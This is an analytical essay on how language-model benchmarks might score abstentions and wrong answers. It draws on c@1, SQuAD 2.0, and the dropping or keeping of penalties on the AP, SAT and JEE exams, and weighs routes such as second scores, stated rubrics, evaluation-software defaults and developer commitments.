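Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) observed in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* that several earlier attempts had failed to produce a commonly accepted way to score unanswered questions. They proposed a measure called c@1, which CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, used in its question-answering evaluations. If a system answers R of n questions correctly and leaves U unanswered, then

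c@1 = (R + U × R/n)/n.

The c@1 formula gives each unanswered question partial credit equal to the system's accuracy on the whole test. On SimpleQA with the usual prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and left 63.2% unanswered, so its c@1 is 0.160 + 0.632 × 0.160, or 0.261. o4-mini got 20.6% right and left 2.6% unanswered, so its c@1 is 0.211. Like the net score, c@1 ranks GPT-5-mini higher, but it produces no negative scores.

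The measure avoids several objections to penalties. It is a single number, nobody has to choose a penalty, and a program that never answers scores zero, the lowest possible score. It also equals accuracy for any system that answers every question, so a maintainer could keep those systems' old scores in the same table.

The drawback of c@1 is that it discourages guessing least in the least accurate models. A model raises its score by answering when its chance of being right is above roughly a/(1 + u), where a is its accuracy and u is the share of questions it leaves unanswered. That threshold is about 10% for GPT-5-mini and about 70% for Gemini 3 Pro. The measure also gives only modest credit for leaving questions unanswered. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 and Grok 4 on net score under the usual SimpleQA prompt, but it would still come last of the four models on c@1, with 0.49 to GPT-5's 0.52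 and Grok 4's 0.51.

Despite its convenience, c@1 did not become standard. None of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined uses it.

### SQuAD 2.0 and questions with no answer

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gives a system a paragraph and asks questions about it. The original questions all had answers in the paragraph, so a system could do well without learning to recognize when the answer was missing. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a second version with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, written by crowdworkers to look like the answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% on the first version scored 66% on the second. These are F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between a response and the correct answer, unlike SimpleQA's F-score.

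SQuAD 2.0 is close to accuracy-only scoring, with "no answer" as one of the possible correct answers. If the source paragraph doesn't contain the answer, only an empty response earns credit, and it earns full credit. An empty response to a question the paragraph does answer earns nothing, the same as a completely wrong one.

SQuAD 2.0 gives a system credit for abstaining when the paragraph lacks the answer, but not when the answer is there and the system can't find it. Suppose a system estimates a probability u that the paragraph lacks the answer and a probability p that its best guess is right. Ignoring partial credit, it scores u on average by abstaining and p by answering, so it should abstain only when u is greater than p. If it estimates that the answer is certainly in the paragraph but its best guess has only a 5% chance of being right, it should still guess.

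SQuAD 2.0's rule was probably easier to keep because abstention is part of the answer key. The maintainers could not stop rewarding it without removing or relabelling the unanswerable questions. They also didn't have to choose a penalty, and releasing a new version let them leave the old scores alone. The test's success shows that developers will compete on a benchmark where abstaining is sometimes correct, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a penalty for guessing on questions that have answers.

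### Unanswerable and unknown questions

A penalty for wrong answers is needed only when a question has an answer that a particular model doesn't know. The best response then depends on how likely the model is to guess correctly and how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a question has no answer, abstaining is correct for every model, and a maintainer can mark it as correct in the answer key.

The SelfAware dataset from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) separates 1,032 questions that three analysts independently judged unanswerable from 2,337 answerable ones on similar subjects. A model could answer all 2,337 and abstain on the rest without ever being unsure. But a less knowledgeable model might be right to say "I don't know" to hundreds of the answerable questions, and an answer key can't show which ones.

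Whether a question is answerable can also depend on what information the system has. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions labelled unanswerable, in six languages. Some were vague or rested on a false premise, but others had answers on the web that were missing from the Wikipedia article the system was given. A system should abstain on those questions if it has only the article, but look further if it has a search engine.

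*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) argues that different kinds of unanswerable question may need different treatment. Legal experts reviewed 573 questions that privacy policies didn't answer. Of the relevant questions, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant questions that were clear, 95.7% were about something a policy could reasonably be expected to cover. A system should ask for clarification when a question is vague, and tell the user that the policy doesn't address it when the question is clear. A grader with only one label for "no answer" would give both responses the same credit.

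### Why the College Board dropped its penalties

The College Board (2010) stopped deducting points for wrong answers on its Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects, starting with the May 2011 exams. Nicholson (2010) reports that all earlier AP exams had used such deductions. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer lost a third of a point when there were four options and a quarter when there were five, according to College Explorations (2010), a blog that quoted the memo announcing the change.

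The College Board adopted accuracy-only scoring for AP exams without claiming that the old scores were invalid. Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced* reproduces a notice saying that research supported both scoring methods. The stated reason for the change was that, as AP expanded, the College Board needed more versions of each exam for students around the world, and counting only correct answers made it simpler to keep those versions comparable in difficulty. A spokesperson gave a similar explanation to The Black and White, a student newspaper. The College Board therefore changed its scoring for the sake of comparability, which is usually a reason for benchmark maintainers to keep the scoring they have.

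The College Board announced in March 2014 that it would remove the penalty from the SAT too, as part of a redesign that took effect in 2016. Students had lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. This time the stated reasons had more to do with students. The College Board's *The Redesigned SAT* says the change would make the test more straightforward, help students use their time efficiently and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the skills being measured. Officials said the redesign as a whole was also meant to reduce any advantage from expensive private tutoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014).

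Competition from the ACT, a rival entrance exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, may have contributed to the SAT dropping its penalty. The ACT had recently overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million students in the class of 2013 taking the ACT and 1.7 million taking the SAT, according to Education Week (2014). The Christian Science Monitor headlined its article *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT*. But the College Board changed the essay, the content and the scoring together, so the timing doesn't show that competition ended the penalty.

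### Connecting old and new exam scores

The College Board warned that a score on the new SAT would not be equivalent to the same score on the old one, and promised conversion tables. It published them in May 2016 with the first scores from the redesigned exam, according to the British Council. Colleges could then compare applicants who had taken different versions.

Research had suggested decades earlier that a test's scores could stay comparable over time even if its instructions about guessing changed. Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, studied SAT verbal tests, a chemistry test and parts of the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam. Some students took the tests with instructions suited to a penalty for wrong answers, and others with instructions suited to counting only correct answers. When the researchers scored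 both groups with the penalty formula, the scores were directly comparable.

This is partly because the usual exam penalty makes blind guesses worth zero on average, so students score about the same whether they guess or leave questions blank. But SimpleQA offers no answer options, so guesses are rarely right, and instructing GPT-5-mini to guess lowered its net score by about 50 points.

A conversion table wouldn't solve the problem either. With SimpleQA's usual prompt, o4-mini has a higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but a much lower net score, so a table that gives higher net scores to higher accuracies would rank the two models in the wrong order. The maintainer would need each model's error rate, and could then calculate the net score directly.

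### An exam that keeps negative marking

India's Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Main, which the country uses to select engineering students, still deducts marks for wrong answers. The National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025) for the 2026 exam sets four marks for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a blank. The penalty is 0.25 of the marks for a correct answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is 20%.

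The effect depends on the type of question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average:

1/4 × 4 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.25

A candidate who wants the highest expected score should never leave a multiple-choice question blank. But each subject also has five questions that require a whole number as the answer. Blind guesses at those are rarely right and usually lose a mark, so the penalty gives candidates a reason to abstain. These questions are more like SimpleQA's than the multiple-choice ones are.

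Errors can also break ties between candidates. If two candidates have the same total score and the same scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the one with the lower ratio of wrong to correct answers ranks higher. A leaderboard could use the same rule to separate models with equal accuracy, though it would rarely change the order.

An exam can have several versions and still penalize wrong answers, as the JEE does. Candidates take it in two sessions and multiple shifts, and the National Testing Agency converts their raw marks to a common scale before merging the results. AP scores are harder to compare across versions because essays and other free-response questions make up much of the score, so the JEE doesn't show that the College Board was wrong to simplify its scoring.

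### What may have kept a rule in place

| Test | Who controlled the rule | What happened to the rule | Relation to other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2002 | NIST | Replaced in 2003 | The task itself also changed |
| c@1 | CLEF's organizers | Used at CLEF, but not by the ten prominent benchmarks | Equals accuracy when every question has an answer |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The dataset's creators | Kept as part of the answer key | New version with separate scores |
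| AP | College Board | Dropped in 2011 | Exam versions had to be comparable |
| SAT | College Board | Dropped in 2016 | Conversion tables |
| JEE Main | National Testing Agency | In force in 2026 | Conversion across shifts |

In all six cases, test-takers or the people who built the systems could know the rule in advance, and the test produced a single overall score. These two features therefore don't explain why some rules lasted and others didn't. Both may help people accept a penalty, but neither was enough to keep it in place.

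Control over the rule matters more, although an organization can use it either to keep a penalty or to remove one. The College Board could remove its penalty without persuading other exam boards, just as the National Testing Agency could keep its own. But many American students could take the ACT instead of the SAT, while an Indian student who wants a place that depends on a JEE rank has to accept the JEE's rules. Most benchmark maintainers are closer to the College Board's position, because developers can report scores on a different benchmark.

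The need to match earlier results did not always preserve the existing rule either. The College Board changed the SAT despite its long series of scores, and it changed the AP exams partly to make comparisons easier. Convenience seems to have mattered at least as much, as it did when HELM dropped calibration. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give maintainers a reason to make any new penalty easy to calculate and to explain its purpose.

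### How far exams are a fair comparison

Exam boards and benchmark maintainers both need to replace old questions, compare results from different versions and explain scores to people with little interest in the formula. The College Board complained about test-taking strategy, and a similar complaint applies to benchmarks, because a developer can train a model to abstain when given one benchmark's instructions without making it more cautious elsewhere.

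The reasons that concern students are harder to apply to models. A penalty for wrong answers can be unfair to people who are more averse to risk, but a developer can retrain an overly cautious model. Unequal access to paid tutoring doesn't affect models either. A student's wrong guesses on the SAT harm nobody else, whereas a model trained to guess may give wrong answers to millions of users. An exam board can therefore tolerate guessing more easily than the maintainer of a benchmark that influences how developers train their models.

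Exam penalties are also much smaller than those proposed for language models. On the AP exams, the SAT and the JEE, answering raised a test-taker's expected score whenever their confidence was above a threshold of only 20% or 25%. The JEE still uses negative marking, but this is weak evidence that developers would accept a threshold of 50% or more.

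## What would get widely used benchmarks to switch

A benchmark has switched in practice only when its maintainer ranks models by the new score and other people quote that score. The maintainer can't control which score other people quote, so some of the routes below begin with someone other than the maintainer.

| Route | Who must act | Main cost | Objection it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
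|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a second score beside accuracy, then rank by it | Maintainers | Checking questions and agreeing on a threshold | Scores must stay comparable with earlier results | Developers can keep quoting accuracy |
| State the scoring rule in the question | Maintainers, or anyone who has the questions | An extra run per model and threshold | No single penalty suits every user | How models behave when nobody states a rule |
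| Record abstentions by default in shared software | A few software teams | Programming and agreed labels | Abstentions are hard to grade consistently (in part) | Which score ranks the models |
| Jointly commit to publishing error and abstention rates | Several developers at once | Unflattering figures | Nobody wants to go first | Developers that don't sign |
| Ask for error rates when buying, auditing or regulating | Organizations outside the field | Staff and expertise | Nobody wants to go first | Public leaderboards may stay as they are |

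### Publishing both scores and promoting one

Ravikumar proposes adding abstention-aware scores to existing benchmarks as secondary metrics, then making them the main metric once they are shown to change the rankings in ways that matter. He names three difficulties: labelling questions that have no answer, choosing the threshold, and losing comparability with old accuracy scores. Reporting accuracy alongside the new scores helps with comparability, and scoring models at a range of thresholds helps with the choice of threshold.

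Someone has to go through the benchmark and label the questions that no model could answer under the test conditions, so that the grader can credit "I don't know" as the right response. Ravikumar gives the example of asking a model for the current time in a village when it has no tool for finding out. A maintainer who only wants to penalize wrong answers can skip this labelling.

Faulty answer keys are harder to ignore. An audit by Gema and colleagues, which Ravikumar cites, found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions on average and in 57% of its virology questions. If every error made the grader reject a correct answer, a model that knew everything would get 93.5% on accuracy but 87 on net score, because each error would turn a point gained into a point lost. Gema and colleagues also re-annotated 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects, which would give MMLU's maintainers a start on correcting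 the answer key.

The weak step in this plan is promoting a side metric to the main ranking. Penalties for wrong answers already change the rankings on SimpleQA, yet Epoch still ranks models by accuracy on its version of the test. Ravikumar takes HELM as his precedent, but HELM's maintainers dropped most of their side metrics from the general leaderboard instead of promoting them. HLE's calibration column has not replaced accuracy either. A maintainer could make promotion more likely by announcing a date for it, preferably the next revision of the questions, when the old series of scores has to end anyway.

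### Putting the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions and adding the scoring rule to each one. In their experiment, they mostly described the rule as credit for abstaining, but a small comparison suggested that models did about as well when they described it as a penalty instead. A maintainer can probably use whichever wording is easier to explain.

Publishing a benchmark both with and without a penalty should satisfy people who want a pure test of knowledge, since the version without the penalty provides one. It also makes caution less of a disadvantage for developers, since the error-reducing technique raised every open-rubric score on SimpleQA.

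Each version requires another run of every model. The experiment covered four models, 4,326 questions and five prompts, and cost roughly 3 cents per question and prompt, including the error-reducing technique. At that rate, running one model through HLE's 2,500 questions would cost about $80. The actual cost would probably be higher, because expert-level questions tend to need longer reasoning.

Some existing prompts are already close to open rubrics. The FrontierMath prompt states the scoring rule, Epoch's prompt for *SimpleQA Verified* tells models to guess, and the AA-Omniscience prompt recommends abstaining over giving a wrong answer. Any of the three would become an open-rubric test if its prompt included a sentence stating a penalty for wrong answers and its scoring formula applied that penalty.

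Maintainers who use Hugging Face could add a version that penalizes wrong answers without replacing the accuracy-only one, since one benchmark can define several tasks, each with its own leaderboard, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. The order of the tasks matters because a leaderboard embedded in another website shows the benchmark's first task unless the site's owner picks a different one, according to *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. Outsiders can also make open-rubric versions of tests with public questions, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA, but not of tests like AA-Omniscience that keep most of their questions private.

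Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that testing a model with the scoring rule stated in the prompt doesn't show how it behaves when no rule is stated. Maintainers who add the rule should therefore keep running the usual prompt as well.

### Defaults in shared software

Many maintainers run their tests with somebody else's program, so its developers have a lot of influence. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model with published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluation programs differed.

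One such program is Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has labels for correct, partly correct, wrong and missing answers. These labels default to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. Inspect normally converts the labels to numbers before it computes accuracy, even if it asks each question only once, so wrong and missing answers are identical by the time accuracy is computed.

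Giving "no answer" half a point by default would be a bad fix. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* labels empty responses and detected refusals "no answer", so a model could earn points by producing nothing. The default would also change scores on existing tests whose maintainers never chose that rule.

Reporting the labels without changing the values would be safer. Inspect already has a function that counts how often each label occurs before conversion, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes. If UK AISI added those counts to the default output, every user would see an abstention rate wherever the grading code assigns an abstention label. UK AISI would also need a standard reason code for admissions of ignorance. The existing codes for a model's failures cover refusals, empty responses and responses in the wrong format. None clearly fits "I don't know", though maintainers can add their own codes.

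A maintainer can already make the net score the headline number in Inspect, an evaluation framework. The grading code needs to return 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and one setting needs to select the average of those values. Without that setting, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score, which is often accuracy.

Formats for sharing results also lose information. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* requires a results file to identify the benchmark and task and give one value. The leaderboard data then contain a rank and that value, with no field for errors or abstentions. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires only a problem number and a single reward for each question, typically 0 for incorrect and 1 for correct.

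Adding an optional field might achieve little. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) describes an audit of 1,108 results from 44 Hugging Face leaderboards. None of the results had the optional mark confirming that an evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, and only 28 of the 44 top-ranked results had anything in the notes field. The account is second-hand, and the auditor, VIDRAFT, makes the model that ranked first on 11 of the leaderboards. But the leaderboard data are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

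Batzner and colleagues' archive faces fewer obstacles. It held more than 200,000 results by May 2026 and can import logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Each metric has its own entry, so contributors could add the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses without waiting for a new field. They can also attach the full responses, so others could grade the abstentions later. But an importer can only copy what the original program saved, so the defaults in programs like Inspect matter more than the archive's format. Requiring abstention rates would exclude many older results, and Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum to avoid such exclusions.

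### Agreements between developers

A joint commitment to publish error and abstention rates would not oblige anyone to build a more cautious model, but it would let readers see the errors that caution prevents as well as the correct answers it loses. If OpenAI had applied the error-reducing technique to GPT-5 and published only accuracy, readers would have seen the loss of correct answers on SimpleQA but not the much larger fall in wrong ones. If enough customers read both accuracy and error rates, each developer would have a reason to reduce errors whatever the others do.

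To be useful, such a commitment would need to name the tests and prompts and require companies to report the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses, from which readers can calculate any other measure. Otherwise, two companies could describe the same performance with very different figures. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, for example, was about three times its share of wrong answers. The prompt can make an even larger difference, as it did to GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA.

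OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some of these figures for some of their models, so they would mainly have to do it consistently. Google would have to change more, because it left the error rate for *SimpleQA Verified* out of its Gemini 3 announcement. Signatories would find it hardest to publish a figure that has worsened since their previous model. Without an outside check, a company could also pick the run or the settings that made its model look most careful.

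### Buyers, auditors and regulators

A large buyer can avoid the argument about penalties because it knows its own stakes. A hospital that wants answers only above 90% confidence could give bidders its own questions, award one point for each correct answer and deduct 9 for each wrong one. It would need to ask for the share of correct answers as well as the error rate, since a model that rarely answers makes few errors.

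Regulation can require evaluation without requiring error rates. Batzner and colleagues describe the EU AI Act as mandating reproducible risk assessments and argue that current evaluation tools are not standardized enough for this. But an assessment can be reproducible and still count only correct answers. For regulation to change scoring, the detailed rules or an auditor's checklist would have to include error rates.

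Outside organizations can also test chatbots without permission. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scores their answers on five criteria, one of which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. In the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several models gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between the UK's four nations. A grader that only compared those answers with a key might have marked some of them correct.

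This kind of testing is slow. Full Fact's staff annotated the responses by hand, and the first phase covered 22 questions. The charity can't refuse to buy a model or ban one, so a developer with poor results risks only its reputation. Full Fact also reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive sees broad agreement that AI companies should accept independent audits. An auditor with access to a company's systems could count errors and abstentions on far more questions, but a company could accept audits without agreeing to publish those counts.

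### Open-weight models and the required format

Several of these routes work best if models abstain in a form that a program can recognize. That could disadvantage open-weight models. Ravikumar points out that a company can retrain a proprietary model to produce the required form, whereas maintainers usually test open-weight models after release, with a fixed prompt. An open-weight model might abstain at the right times and still lose points because it phrased the abstention differently.

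An error penalty makes formatting mistakes more harmful to a model's score. Inspect's standard tools for extracting answers mark a response wrong if it lacks the expected pattern. A model that writes "I'm not certain" instead of the required phrase gets zero under accuracy-only scoring, the same as for a proper abstention, but loses a point if the penalty is 1. If a model broke the format as often as Qwen3-VL-8B did in Tripathi's test of visual questions, counting those responses as errors instead of abstentions would lower its net score by about 16 points.

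Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks supply the prompt that tells models how to abstain. Hugging Face's registration format already has a place for a prompt. Its example entry for HLE includes an instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and a maintainer could add a line about abstaining. Every model would then receive the same instruction, and developers would not have to retrain their models.

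A shared prompt is less effective with small models that follow instructions poorly. Maintainers can at least report format failures separately, using the reason code Inspect already assigns, so readers can see how much of a low score comes from formatting. The new line would also change the prompt, so the maintainer would have to run each model with both prompts to continue the old accuracy series.

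### Languages that get fewer answers

Penalties could also make models abstain much more in some languages than in others. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are in Swahili, and a model would get 40 of them right if it answered them all. The table shows what three policies for those questions add to the model's overall scores.

| Policy on the Swahili questions | Correct | Wrong | Points of accuracy | Points of net score |
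|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 40 | 60 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| Answer only the 30 it is surest of | 27 | 3 | +2.7 | +2.4 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net score favours selective answering. But if the model can't tell its good Swahili answers from its bad ones, the developer gains two points by making it decline every question in Swahili. Swahili speakers would avoid 60 false answers and lose 40 correct ones. Whether that is better for them depends on what they are asking about, and the developer would have made the choice for them. The benchmark's overall abstention rate would rise by ten points, and nothing would show that the whole increase came from one language.

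The separate abstention rates that Ravikumar recommends would reveal this. He also wants accuracy on attempted questions reported beside them, but that accuracy is an imperfect guide because it mixes answers the model was sure of with answers it nearly withheld. A more direct check is to tell the model to guess on the questions it skipped. If it gets 40% of the skipped Swahili questions right but only 10% of the skipped English ones, it has been applying a stricter standard in Swahili.

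Inspect can calculate a metric separately for each group if the maintainer has labelled every question, but sharing the results is harder. According to EvalEval's *Review summary*, a contributor to a July 2026 review of the Every Eval Ever format complained that the format can't distinguish a score for one language from an average over all of them. Readers could therefore mistake the Swahili abstention rate for the rate on the whole test. The review had 79 open comments, so there was still time to fix this.

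### Signs that a route is working

If publishing a second score alongside accuracy is enough to get benchmarks to switch, maintainers will start to sort their tables by the new score and developers will quote it when they launch models. If nobody has done either after a year or two, the new score will probably disappear, as HELM's calibration metric did.

The effect of open rubrics depends partly on which version developers quote. If they quote only the version without a penalty, the field gains a fairer test of knowledge but little incentive to reduce errors. If they quote both, the next step is to check whether errors also fall under the usual prompt, as they should if models are becoming more cautious in general.

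A new software default should have an effect within months and reach everyone who updates the program, including people with no interest in abstention. Researchers could measure the effect by counting how many new records in Batzner and colleagues' archive include an abstention rate. A rise would show that the data needed for a switch exist, but not that any developer has acted on them.

A commitment between developers should reduce errors more at companies that sign it than at those that don't. The commitment would be tested when a signatory's new model guesses more than its predecessor, because the company would then have to publish a worse figure or break its promise. Pressure from buyers should have a narrower effect, making models more cautious first in the buyers' own fields and on questions that developers haven't seen.

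The clearest sign of a switch would be a developer launching a model and presenting its lower accuracy and fewer errors as an improvement. OpenAI has come close with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on a test of obscure facts. Doing the same with a flagship model, on a mathematics or coding test that competitors also quote, would be much riskier.
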